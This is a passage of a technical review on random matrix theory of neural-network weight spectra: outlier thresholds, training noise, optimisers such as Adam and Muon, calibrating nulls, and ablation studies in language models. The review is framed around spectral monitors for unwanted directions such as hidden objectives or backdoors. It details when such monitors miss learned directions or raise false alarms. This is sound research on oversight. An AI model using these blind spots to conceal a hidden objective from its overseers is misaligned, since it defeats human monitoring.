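Park and colleagues tested their phase diagram by training networks to estimate people's ages from about 20,000 photographs of faces. Each network had 12,288 inputs, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons. No teacher matrix is known for this task, so they trained networks from different random initial weights and measured how well the top singular directions of the first layer agreed between runs. Directions learned from the data should recur across runs, unlike those produced by noise.

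After 300 passes through the data, the test error was low only for a limited range of step sizes and initial weights. In that range, a whole set of leading directions came to align across runs, while in the disordered region the leading directions aligned no more than random ones would.

At larger step sizes, training still converged, but to a poor solution. These runs also agreed on a leading direction, but it closely matched the main pattern of variation among the photographs. An outlier that recurs between runs can therefore reflect the input data instead of anything the network has learned about the task. A network with three hidden layers gave similar results, although the analysis covered only its first layer.

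These experiments support the division into regions, but they don't test the formula for the crossing time, because nobody knows the strength of the true signal in this task. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and Park and colleagues leave its effect on the threshold to future work.

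### Outliers that disappear

In Park's linear model with unlimited data and a step size below 1, an outlier that appears in the weights stays there. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) found that an outlier can disappear if the data are limited and noisy and the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The bulk can then grow during training until it reabsorbs the outlier.

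Their student is also a linear layer with a rank-one teacher, but the correct answers in its training data include random noise. It learns by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Consider a direction in which the inputs have size λ, meaning that λ is the corresponding singular value of the input matrix. At time t, three quantities describe the weights along this direction:

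- the fraction of the initial weights that remains, e^(−λ²t);
- the fraction of the teacher learned, 1 − e^(−λ²t);
- the noise absorbed from the training answers, which is proportional to (1 − e^(−λ²t))/λ.

The division by λ in the last expression makes the outlier temporary. If the inputs in some direction are small, the student needs large weights there to fit the same amount of noise.

In the main example, λ is 1 for half the directions and 0.1 for the other half, so the student learns the second half 100 times more slowly. At t = 5 it has learned 99% of the teacher in the fast directions and 5% in the slow ones. The absorbed noise is about 1.0 in the fast directions and 0.5 in the slow ones. At t = 500 the student has learned at least 99% of the teacher in every direction, but the noise in the slow directions has reached 9.9, so the bulk is much wider than at t = 5.

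Whether an outlier appears depends on the teacher's strength θ. With as many examples as input dimensions, the threshold falls during training to a minimum of 1.69, then rises toward about 6.6, the value the equations give as t goes to infinity. A teacher weaker than 1.69 never produces an outlier, and one stronger than about 6.6 produces an outlier that stays. Between these values, the outlier appears and later merges back into the bulk, as it did in a simulation with θ = 6. If the inputs are equally large in every direction, the threshold only falls, to 0.71, so no outlier disappears. Numerical results support the conjecture that these three outcomes are the only possible ones.

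The outlier disappears because the noise has increased, even though the student has by then learned the teacher more completely than when the outlier was visible. A final spectrum without an outlier is therefore weak evidence that no such direction was learned, and a monitor that checks only the final weights could miss a direction that earlier checkpoints would have shown. Subtracting the initial weights would not help, because the difference would still contain the absorbed noise.

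Less data makes detection much harder. With one example per hundred dimensions, the lowest threshold during training rises from 1.69 to about 41. As the amount of data falls, the outlier for a teacher of fixed strength is visible for a shorter period, and eventually it never appears.

The same pattern appeared in simulations beyond the solvable case. With input sizes spread continuously between 0.1 and 5, teachers of strength 2 and 3 were visible only temporarily, while one of strength 10 stayed visible. In a two-layer network with hyperbolic tangent units, outliers appeared in both layers at t ≈ 0.5 and were gone by t = 20.

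The researchers also trained one layer of self-attention, which language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. Of its three weight matrices (query, key and value), the value matrix had outliers from about t = 2 to t = 50, and their overlap with the teacher was 0.47 at t = 10. The query matrix had a weaker signal that faded more slowly. The key matrix also developed outliers, but their overlap with the teacher was no better than chance, so a monitor could have used them to detect that the matrix had changed, but their direction carried no information about the teacher.

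The theory has limits as a guide to monitoring. It describes the eigenvalues of A + Aᵀ, where A is the student's weight matrix, because these are easier to calculate than the singular values of A. Its thresholds therefore don't carry over directly to an ordinary spectral monitor. The disappearance also depends on the student fitting the noise in a fixed set of examples, which is more plausible in fine-tuning that repeats a small dataset many times than in pretraining, where a language model learns from a very large body of text and sees most of it only a few times.

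### The BBP time of a deep network

Both linear models assume that the teacher's direction is unrelated to the initial random weights. This assumption fails in a deep network because each layer's gradient depends on the other layers' random weights, through both the backpropagated signal and the activations. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, developed a theory that allows for this dependence. They define the BBP time as the smallest number of training steps after which an outlier exists.

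The calculation uses dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics. In a very wide network, each neuron receives so many small influences that their combined effect depends only on a few averages. The first stage follows these averages through training, which gives the statistics of the learned directions and of their dependence on the initial weights. The second stage uses these statistics to build a 4S by 4S matrix, where S is the number of rank-one changes that training has added. An outlier exists at any value z outside the bulk where this matrix has determinant zero. The BBP time is the first training step at which such a z exists.

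The theory covers two regimes. In the first, a nonlinear network becomes infinitely wide while the number of inputs, the batch size and the number of steps stay fixed. In the second, the network is linear but can have several layers, and its width, input dimension and amount of data grow in proportion. The number of outputs stays fixed in both. Training then leaves the bulk in place, unlike in Park's model, and an outlier appears only because the signal grows.

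The theory's predictions agreed closely with measurements on networks small enough for the full calculation. For example, it correctly predicted how the largest eigenvalues grew during training in a hyperbolic tangent network with three hidden layers and ten inputs. In deep linear networks, it predicted the outliers that separated from an unchanged bulk.

The calculation quickly becomes too large for realistic tasks. Lauditi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, for 1,000 steps with 128 images per step. S would then be 128,000, and the matrix would have 512,000 rows. They therefore checked only the general pattern, which held. The bulk stayed in place, a few outliers separated from it, and networks with 256 channels per layer behaved much like those with 2,048.

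The BBP time also depends on how developers adjust the initial weights and learning rates for larger networks. One set of rules for doing this, μP, is designed to keep learning similar across sizes. In the linear networks, the BBP time varied much less with width under μP than under an older alternative. If this held for realistic networks, a developer could measure when a known behaviour produces an outlier in a small model and use that to plan how to monitor a large one.

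### Language models

Training reshaped the whole bulk in Lauditi and colleagues' language models, so the picture of a fixed bulk with a few outliers did not hold for them. These models had six layers and widths from 192 to 1,536, and they learned from 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Training also reshaped the bulk, to a lesser degree, in a classifier for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs with many more categories.

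The proposed explanation is that a language model has many more outputs than its layers have dimensions, because it scores every token in its vocabulary, here about 50,000. Each training step can then add as many learned directions as the layer has dimensions, instead of a few.

In a very wide two-layer linear network with as many outputs as inputs and a teacher made of random numbers, every eigenvalue of the first layer's scaled covariance matrix is close to 1 before training. After one gradient step, with the parameter that controls the strength of learning set to 1, the eigenvalues fill a continuous band from 1 to 5. Learning causes the whole spread, but there is no outlier, and the band has the same shape as one produced by noise. Lauditi and colleagues solved this case only for a single step.

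Their experiments don't isolate the number of outputs as the cause, because the optimizer also differed. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent, while the ImageNet classifier and the language models were trained with Adam. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, switching to Adam was enough to give a single-output network a heavy-tailed spectrum, in which large eigenvalues become gradually rarer instead of stopping at a sharp edge. That network also explained the most test variance, 79%.

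So none of these theories predicts when a particular behaviour will produce an outlier during a language model's pretraining. Fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour may add only a few directions, which is closer to what the theories assume, but it starts from a matrix that training has already reshaped. A new direction could still produce an outlier in that matrix, but how strong it must be depends on the shape of the existing spectrum's upper end and on how the new direction relates to those already there.

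## What does real training noise do to the threshold?

Real training noise usually raises the threshold, and it can produce outliers even without a signal. The thresholds so far assume a textbook null (a model of the data without a signal) in which the noise entries are independent and have the same variance. In training, noise is stronger in some directions than in others and sometimes takes extreme values. Momentum makes successive updates resemble each other, and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) rescales the result.

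### How training noise differs from the textbook null

Gradient noise tends to be strongest in directions of high curvature, where the slope of the loss changes fastest. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) found that within a fully connected layer, the noise variance grows roughly as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. A direction with 100 times the curvature of another therefore has roughly 100 to 10,000 times the noise variance. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) derives an exponent of exactly 1 for kernel regression, a simpler kind of model.

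The weights then fluctuate more in some directions than in others. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) predicts the size of the fluctuation in each curvature direction from separate measurements of noise and curvature. The predictions agreed well with the fluctuations observed in a small image classifier.

The noise in language model gradients can also contain outliers. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (Jiang, Semenov and Stich, 2026) splits each gradient into a signal, approximated by the gradient of a very large batch, and a remainder, which is the noise. The noise often had a few singular values far larger than the signal's, with directions nearly perpendicular to the signal's main directions. A monitor checking one such gradient would detect a clear outlier caused only by the choice of batch.

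Noise can be non-Gaussian without causing problems if extreme values are rare. Féral and Péché (2008), in *The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population*, proved that when the signal is below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates just as it does for Gaussian noise, provided the noise is independent, symmetric and rarely extreme. Heavy-tailed noise can produce outliers without any signal, because a single large entry is itself a rank-one matrix. In the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, an entry larger than the BBP threshold of 64σ produces an outlier. If the noise is Gaussian, the largest of the layer's 16.8 million entries is typically about 5.4σ. But if the chance of an entry exceeding a size t falls only as 1/t³, about 12 entries exceed 64σ, and each produces an outlier.

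In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) model language-model training under a condition where the variance may be infinite, in which case σ would not exist. According to *Open Problem* (2026), they measured a small language model and found heavy-tailed noise in both individual weights and whole matrices. They also found that the noise grows with the gradient, so an alarm level set at one stage of training may be wrong at another. Adding up many steps helps if the variance is finite, because sums of independent noise become more Gaussian.

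Momentum replaces each gradient g with a running average, m = β·(previous m) + (1 − β)g, where β is often 0.9. The noise in two updates k steps apart then has a correlation of β^k. In a window of ten single-step updates with β = 0.9 and no signal, the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is about 73% of the sum of all the eigenvalues, instead of the 10% that independent noise would give. A monitor with a threshold set for independent noise would raise an alarm on every window.

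The developer can undo this for plain gradient descent with momentum, since (m − β·previous m)/(1 − β) recovers the gradient exactly, where m is the momentum average. Widely spaced checkpoints also reduce the correlation between neighbouring rows, to about 2.5% when the checkpoints are 200 steps apart. That correlation still spreads the ten eigenvalues by about 5% in either direction. This is 100 times the spread that independent noise would cause in Xu's network, but much less than the spread Xu measured.

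### A threshold for any noise spectrum

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derived a threshold that doesn't require uniform noise. Take a layer with m rows and n columns, where r = m/n is at most 1, and let b be the upper edge of the noise's singular values. For z above b, define φ(z) as the average of z/(z² − t²) over all the noise singular values t. An outlier appears when

θ > 1/√D(b), where D(z) = φ(z) · (rφ(z) + (1 − r)/z).

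For a square layer, this reduces to θ > 1/φ(b). With uniform noise in the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, b is 128σ and φ(b) is 1/(64σ), which gives the familiar threshold of 64σ.

When more of the noise lies near the edge, φ(b) is larger and the threshold is lower. The threshold is therefore high if most of the noise lies far below the edge and only a thin tail reaches it.

For uniform noise, the overlap rises gradually from zero as the signal passes the threshold. If the edge is thin enough that the density of singular values falls to zero faster than linearly there, the overlap instead jumps to a positive value, according to the formula in the same paper. An outlier would then give some information about the signal's direction as soon as it appeared.

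The analysis still assumes that the noise has no outliers of its own and that the signal's direction is unrelated to the noise. The spikes in language-model gradients violate the first assumption.

### An example with two noise levels

Suppose the 4,096 by 4,096 layer contains no signal, and its noise has variance σ² in most rows but 4σ² in ten of them. Each of the ten noisier rows acts as a spike of strength h = 3, above the threshold of 1 for a square matrix, so they produce ten outliers near 148σ, beyond the bulk edge at 128σ. No test of the singular values alone could distinguish these outliers from learned directions of the right strength.

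Now suppose that 10% of the rows, about 410, have the higher variance. They are too many to appear as separate outliers, and they stretch the bulk instead. Let τ be a row's noise variance divided by σ². Marchenko and Pastur's theory also covers rows of unequal variance, and combining it with the general threshold gives a short recipe for a square layer. Find the number u, larger than every τ, for which the average of τ²/(u − τ)² over the rows equals 1. Then, in units of √n·σ, which is 64σ here,

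threshold = 1/√(average of 1/(u − τ)) and bulk edge = u/threshold.

Uniform noise has τ = 1 everywhere, so u = 2, the threshold is 1 and the edge is 2, as before. With the two noise levels, u = 5.30, so the threshold is 120σ and the edge is 181σ. Uniform noise with the same average variance, 1.3σ², would have a threshold of 73σ and an edge of 146σ.

A monitor that assumed uniform noise would therefore report about 190 false outliers, the noise singular values between 146σ and 181σ. It would also classify some signals as detectable when they are far too weak. The effect is larger for a signal confined to the quiet rows, which has to reach 133σ to produce an outlier but would need only 62σ if the noisy rows were left out of the matrix.

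Dividing each row by its own noise level makes the noise uniform again and lowers the threshold for an evenly spread signal from 120σ to 67σ. Each row's noise level is easy to estimate from its 4,096 entries. Curvature makes the noise vary along arbitrary directions, which is much harder to correct because the developer has to estimate a full covariance matrix. Errors in that estimate raise the threshold, according to Nadakuditi and Silverstein's formula.

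### What optimisers do to the spectrum

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. When noise dominates the gradient, this division gives every weight's update roughly the same noise variance. In the example, Adam would rescale the noisy rows automatically.

Dividing the entries by different numbers also changes the signal. A rank-one matrix stays rank-one only if each divisor is the product of a row factor and a column factor. Otherwise the signal spreads over several directions, each weaker than the original.

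Making the entries equal in size does not make the singular values equal. In the extreme case, the optimiser keeps only the sign of each entry. Jiang and colleagues note that the largest singular value of such an m by n update lies between √max(m, n) and √(mn), which is between 64 and 4,096 for the 4,096 by 4,096 layer. If the signs are random, the largest singular value is about 128.

AdamW, the version of Adam usually used for language models, adds weight decay, which shrinks all the weights by a small fraction at every step. Each update therefore includes a small multiple of the current weights. Because the weights change slowly, this decay term is the kind of persistent direction a window is designed to detect, even though it does not depend on that step's training data. The developer knows the decay rate and learning rate and can subtract the term.

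Muon goes further than Adam. It computes the singular value decomposition of the momentum matrix, or an approximation, and replaces every nonzero singular value with 1. The resulting update has no outliers, however strong the signal was. It also has no meaningful top direction, because any direction is a singular vector when all the singular values are equal. *Musec* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon.

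Muon's flattened updates still contain the signal, however, and it can accumulate across updates. For a faint signal in a square layer with uniform Gaussian noise, flattening the singular values preserves 8/(3π), or about 85%, of the signal's strength relative to the noise. If the noise in successive updates is independent, the threshold for the sum of many Muon updates is therefore only about 18% higher than for the sum of the matrices before flattening. Flattening might even help with the noise spikes in language-model gradients, because it reduces each spike to the size of the other singular values. A monitor of a model trained with Muon should use the spectrum of summed updates or weight differences rather than that of a single update.

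*Muon is Not That Special* (2026) gives another reason not to read much into the singular values of one update. Its experimental optimiser Kaon replaces them with random numbers and trains about as well as Muon. Whether the spectrum of a Kaon update has outliers depends on those random numbers, not on what the network is learning.

The optimiser also affects the spectrum of the finished weights. A common summary of the spectrum is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 for a single direction, about 1,024 for pure noise in the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, and 4,096 for a Muon update of that layer. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that the attention weights of a small language model had a higher stable rank with Muon than with Adam throughout pretraining. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*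 (2026) reports that under AdamW the stable rank collapsed in a small language model but not in an image classifier. An alarm level calibrated with one optimiser, or on one kind of task, may therefore be wrong for another.

### Calibrating the null from data

Developers can't derive the null for real training from theory, so they have to estimate it. The simplest way is to fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to the middle of the observed spectrum and place the threshold at the fitted edge. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) does this using the median squared singular value.

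*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compares two ways of fitting the law, BEMA and Gaussian broadening. BEMA matches the middle of the spectrum to the values the law predicts and adds a Tracy–Widom correction for finite size. Gaussian broadening smooths the singular values into a curve and fits the law's density to it. Across three image classifiers, the two methods' outlier counts were within a few of each other in many layers. They differed most in a layer with 1,024 singular values, where BEMA counted 226 outliers and Gaussian broadening counted 260. Keeping only the outliers in every layer of one network gave an accuracy of 76.3% with either method.

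So the choice between the two methods made little practical difference. But both assume independent noise of equal variance, so their agreement doesn't support that assumption. Nishikawa and colleagues also chose networks for which earlier tests had rejected heavy-tailed spectra. In the two-level example, a fit that matched the quiet rows would put the edge at 128σ and give about 330 outliers in pure noise.

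The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is unreliable for checking the fit because it assumes independent observations. The eigenvalues of a random matrix repel each other and follow the predicted law much more closely than independent draws would. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, simulated 1,000 matrices of Gaussian noise, and the test gave every one a p-value above 0.99. They therefore calibrated their own fits against whole simulated matrices.

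A second approach is to shuffle all the entries of the matrix at random, which destroys any learned pattern. The largest singular value across many shuffles gives an empirical edge. Shuffling also destroys differences between rows, so this estimate is too low when the noise is uneven. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, compares the observed eigenvalues with those of random data of the same size. A common version shuffles each variable separately, which for a layer could mean shuffling within each row.

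Shuffling the entries within each row keeps the row variances, but it turns strong signals into noise. If a wanted skill has strength 4,096σ in the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, its squared norm equals that of the noise. Shuffling spreads this signal over the whole matrix, which doubles the apparent variance and raises the estimated edge from 128σ to 181σ. An unwanted direction of strength 128σ would then go unnoticed, because its outlier, at 160σ, is below the estimated edge. Removing the strongest components before shuffling reduces this problem.

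Shuffling the order of the updates within a window doesn't change the singular values, because it only reorders the rows of the matrix. Shuffling each weight's values over time gives a null distribution, but without the correlations that momentum produces.

Reference runs avoid most of these problems because they use the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and kind of data as the observed run.

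| Source of the null | What it preserves | What it loses | Edge in the two-level example (true edge 181σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchenko–Pastur law fitted to the bulk | Typical noise level | Uneven, heavy-tailed or correlated noise | about 128σ |
| Shuffling all entries | The set of values, including extremes | Row differences, all correlations | 146σ |
| Shuffling within each row | The values in each row | Correlations between entries | 181σ |
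| Reference runs | Everything the runs have in common | Nothing systematic, but few runs give a rough estimate | 181σ |

The drawback of reference runs is that a developer needs many of them. If a new run is no different from K reference runs, the chance that its top singular value is higher than all of theirs is 1/(K + 1). A false alarm rate of 1% therefore takes 99 reference runs if the developer makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Using many windows or layers from each run reduces the number of runs needed, but windows and layers from the same run are not independent. The best comparison is the most specific one, such as a control model trained on the same prompts.

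### Outliers that survive shuffling

The spectrum of a shuffled weight matrix can have outliers too. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) called these outliers Correlation Traps and linked them to overfitting. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on test data, and kept training long after test accuracy had risen. A small network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits eventually lost much of its test accuracy while still classifying nearly all the training images correctly.

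Prakash and Martin count traps by shuffling the entries of each layer, fitting the Marchenko–Pastur law, and looking for eigenvalues that lie beyond its edge by more than Tracy–Widom fluctuations. In the digit network, they found almost none before test accuracy declined, but an average of 38.2 across its three layers at one late checkpoint, when test accuracy was about 50%. Traps also appeared during the decline in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition and in a GPT-2-style model. Weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the loss of accuracy.

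Shuffling a matrix destroys all information about where the weights were, so any outlier that consistently survives shuffling must come from the values themselves. One possible cause is a nonzero mean, which adds a constant matrix of rank one, but subtracting the mean reduced the count only to 36.4. The remaining candidate is a heavy tail of large weights. Zeroing the largest weights, one for each trap, reduced the count to 22.8. Prakash and Martin conclude that traps are more complex than a few large weights, but a tail with many more large weights than they removed would also explain the result.

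But traps seem to affect behaviour. Prakash and Martin mapped each one back to the original positions of the weights and removed it while training continued. Test accuracy rose from 50.3% to 64.5%, compared with 50.8% for ordinary further training and 58.9% when they edited the largest weights instead. Removal did not always help, because some traps had no effect and others supported correct predictions. They also found traps in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b but have not tested what those do.

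A spectral monitor should take its alarm level directly from the singular values of the shuffled matrices, because a Marchenko–Pastur edge fitted to them can be too low when the weights have extreme values.

### Ordinary learning also produces outliers

Even a perfect model of the noise would leave the harder problem of telling an anomalous change from the changes training is meant to make. Those intended changes also produce strong outliers, so an outlier is evidence of structure but not necessarily of an anomaly. The image classifiers that Nishikawa and colleagues examined had between 10 and 260 outliers per layer after ordinary training.

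Under every null based on shuffling or on the bulk of the spectrum, ordinary learning counts as part of the signal. A reference run can make it part of the background instead, but the general threshold then no longer applies unchanged, because ordinary learning produces its own outliers and an unwanted behaviour may well use some of the same directions.

Subtracting the reference run's weight difference works only if both runs learn the skill in nearly the same direction. Suppose the skill has strength 1,000σ in each run, and its input and output directions each differ by 10° between the runs. Subtraction leaves two components, each of strength 1,000σ × sin 10°, or 174σ. Subtraction also combines the noise of the two runs, which raises the threshold from 64σ to 91σ, but both components still exceed it. The monitor would report two new directions although neither run had learned anything unwanted.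 To avoid this, the developer must know how much the directions of ordinary learning vary between runs, which a single reference run cannot show.

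## How much of what a trained network has learned shows up as outliers?

Outliers account for much of what a trained network can do, but networks also learn things that produce no outlier. Most of the evidence comes from deleting part of the spectrum of a trained network's weights and measuring how much its performance drops.

### Six classes of weight spectra

In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) sorted the weight matrices of trained networks into six classes. They produced the first five in a small image classifier by changing only the batch size.

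| Class | Shape of the spectrum | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko–Pastur law fits the whole spectrum | 250 or more |
| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues lie just above the bulk edge | 100 |
| Bulk plus spikes | Clear outliers lie beyond a random-looking bulk | 32 |
| Bulk decay | The upper edge blurs into a tail | below 32 |
| Heavy-tailed | Large eigenvalues become gradually rarer, with no clear edge | 2 |
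| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero | – |

Test accuracy improved as the batches got smaller, except at the smallest sizes. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) repeated the experiment with a similar network and also found rank collapse, at a batch size of 5.

The theory of the BBP threshold describes the first three classes. LeNet5, a 1998 design for reading handwritten digits, fits it well. In one of its layers, with 500 eigenvalues, the bulk ended at about 3.5, a few eigenvalues lay between 3.5 and 5, and clear outliers reached about 25. In AlexNet, a much larger image classifier from 2012, Martin and Mahoney found a layer that the Marchenko–Pastur law could not fit, and nearly all the other large networks they examined resembled AlexNet. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the longer version of their paper, concludes that the standard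 theory is not appropriate for the bulk-decay and heavy-tailed classes.

The number of outliers also depends on the task. The 226 outliers that Nishikawa and colleagues counted were in a layer trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The same method gave a count of only 51 when the training data was handwritten digits.

### A boundary between noise and information

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, examined the singular vectors as well as the singular values of several image classifiers. In a large random matrix, the entries of each singular vector follow a normal distribution, so a vector whose entries deviate from that distribution is evidence of learning. Most of the singular vectors looked random, and the exceptions belonged mainly to the largest singular values.

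In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) found that the singular vectors in one layer stopped looking random at a singular value of about 2.3. A Marchenko–Pastur fit put the bulk edge at about 2, so the two methods roughly agree. About 14% of the singular values lay above the boundary. When they set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, test accuracy held up until they reached the largest ones.

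They then trained networks on images with some or all of the labels shuffled. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them, since no rule connects them to the images. In one layer of a network trained on correct labels, they could remove about 90% of the singular values before accuracy on the training images fell sharply. With all the labels shuffled, accuracy fell sharply after they removed about 30%. The memorised labels therefore depended on intermediate singular values, whose vectors passed the test for randomness.

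A second result supports this. When 40% of the labels were shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values improved accuracy on new images by up to 2.5 points. We would expect this if the removed part contained the memorised errors.

So a network can learn something that can't be told apart from noise in either its singular values or its singular vectors. It is an open question whether a hidden objective would be stored the same way. A network may need many faint directions to memorise random labels, because the labels have nothing in common, but a consistent disposition or a backdoor with a single trigger could be stored in fewer, stronger directions.

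The boundary also depends on how long training continues. When Staats and colleagues kept training networks long after the networks had fit every training label, removing singular values no longer improved test accuracy. They concluded that information and noise had mixed.

### Learning that leaves the spectrum almost unchanged

A network can also learn by changing its weights very little, which researchers call lazy learning. Thamm and colleagues produced it by multiplying the network's final scores by a constant, so tiny changes in weights had large effects on the output. After training on CIFAR-10, the layer they examined had almost the same spectrum as its random initial weights. The network still classified 50.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 55.2% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

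Restoring the layer's initial weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something. But the change was too small, compared with the initial weights, to affect the spectrum. Thamm and colleagues recommend examining the weight difference instead, which in their networks contained a low-rank part that carried relevant information. This favours monitors that use weight differences or updates over those that use only the current weights.

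Subtracting the initial weights does not help if the learned change itself looks random. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a student network that perfectly copies a teacher with random weights. The student has learned everything it could, but its spectrum is that of noise. They expect spectral analysis to work best when the data contain a rule that a low-rank matrix can represent, as seems to be the case in image classification.

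### Removing outliers and bulk from language models

In August 2026, *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* examined the query, key, value and output matrices in the attention layers of 11 language models. The researchers fitted a bulk edge to each matrix. They then tested four of the models, without retraining, after setting to zero either every singular value above the edge (the outliers) or a random selection from below it. The random selection was equal in number to the outliers or to 75% of them.

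The tests were HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a passage), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each removal.

| Model and matrices | Part removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all four | All outliers | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |
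| LLaMA-1-7B, all four | Bulk, 75% of outlier count | 76.1 → 75.4 | 35.2 → 29.2 | 79.3 → 79.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, all four | Bulk, 75% of outlier count | 76.0 → 73.7 | 45.8 → 35.8 | 79.0 → 77.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, all four | Bulk, 100% of outlier count | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, output only | Bulk, 100% of outlier count | 82.1 → 78.9 | 66.0 → 60.6 | 81.2 → 79.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value only | Bulk, 100% of outlier count | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |
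| Guessing | | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Without its outliers, Mistral-7B did little better than guessing. Removing bulk from all four matrices had much less effect on HellaSwag and PIQA, but it lowered MMLU scores by 6 to 13 points. Those drops are large relative to how far the models had scored above guessing, since LLaMA-1-7B lost 6 of its 10 points above that level and LLaMA-2-7B lost 13 of its 21. The researchers suggest that factual knowledge is spread more widely across the spectrum than the skills HellaSwag and PIQA measure.

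The value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B are an exception to the general pattern. Removing about 219 of the 1,024 singular values in each, all from below the edge, lowered the model's MMLU score to the level of guessing. Several attention heads share each set of values in this model, and its value matrices showed no clean separation between outliers and bulk.

What this result implies about outliers depends on how the researchers defined them. For a square matrix, their method estimates the noise variance as half the median squared singular value. With the standard formula for the edge, this puts the cutoff at √2 times the median singular value. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of pure noise, the cutoff would be at about 73σ, although the true edge is at 128σ, and about 31% of the singular values would count as outliers. In LLaMA-2-7B's query matrices, which are this size, 37% did. The experiment therefore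 compares roughly the top third of the spectrum with the rest. Some of the singular values classed as signal may belong to the bulk, and the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from true outliers.

The comparison is also uneven. In LLaMA-2-7B's query matrices, the outliers make up about 88% of the squared norm, while an equal number of randomly chosen bulk values makes up about 7%. No model had both removals applied to all four matrices. The study removed outliers from all four in Mistral-7B, but removed bulk values from all four only in the two older LLaMA models.

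*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) avoids the problem of unequal size by dividing the spectrum into ten groups with equal shares of the squared norm and adding a random change of the same total size to one group at a time. Changes to the groups with the largest singular values harmed general ability most, so the importance of the top of the spectrum is not due to its size alone.

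Removing the bulk can hurt a network's accuracy even when training stored nothing there. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, trained two copies of an image classifier and froze the first two layers of one copy at their random initial values. They then removed 80% of the singular value total from those two layers in both copies. The copy with trained layers still reached 50% accuracy, but the copy with frozen layers did no better than guessing. The frozen layers had learned nothing, but later layers had learned to rely on the details of their output.

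The MMLU drops could have the same cause. They show that language models use the bulk, but the shuffled-label experiments are better evidence that training can store information there. Average scores also don't show where in the network a particular behaviour is located. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) warns that changing weights in this way may not identify the smallest circuit responsible for a given response.

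### The smallest singular values

Outliers can also lie below the bulk if the matrix is not square, as in the spiked covariance model. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, training can produce such an outlier by weakening the layer's response to an input direction until the corresponding singular value falls below 64σ, the lower edge of the noise.

Staats and colleagues found such low outliers in two older language models, BERT and Pythia, and in Llama-8B. They compared the singular vectors with the main directions of variation in each layer's input activations. At both ends of one BERT layer's spectrum, the best match had a cosine above 0.5, whereas unrelated directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.1. Matches inside the bulk were much weaker. In Pythia, the directions with large singular values began to match the activations within the first 1,000 training steps, while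 those with the smallest values did so only late in pretraining.

To test whether the small values matter, the researchers ranked each matrix's singular values and divided them into ten equal groups. They then removed one group at a time from every matrix of a given type in Pythia and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth did the most harm. In the matrices that expand and contract the activations between attention layers, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing a middle group.

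A small singular value can matter more than a larger one. Removing the ith component changes the layer's output by sᵢ(vᵢ·a), where a is the incoming activation. If the activations are large along vᵢ, the change can be considerable even when sᵢ is small.

Fine-tuning seemed to make the small singular values more important. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. The 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

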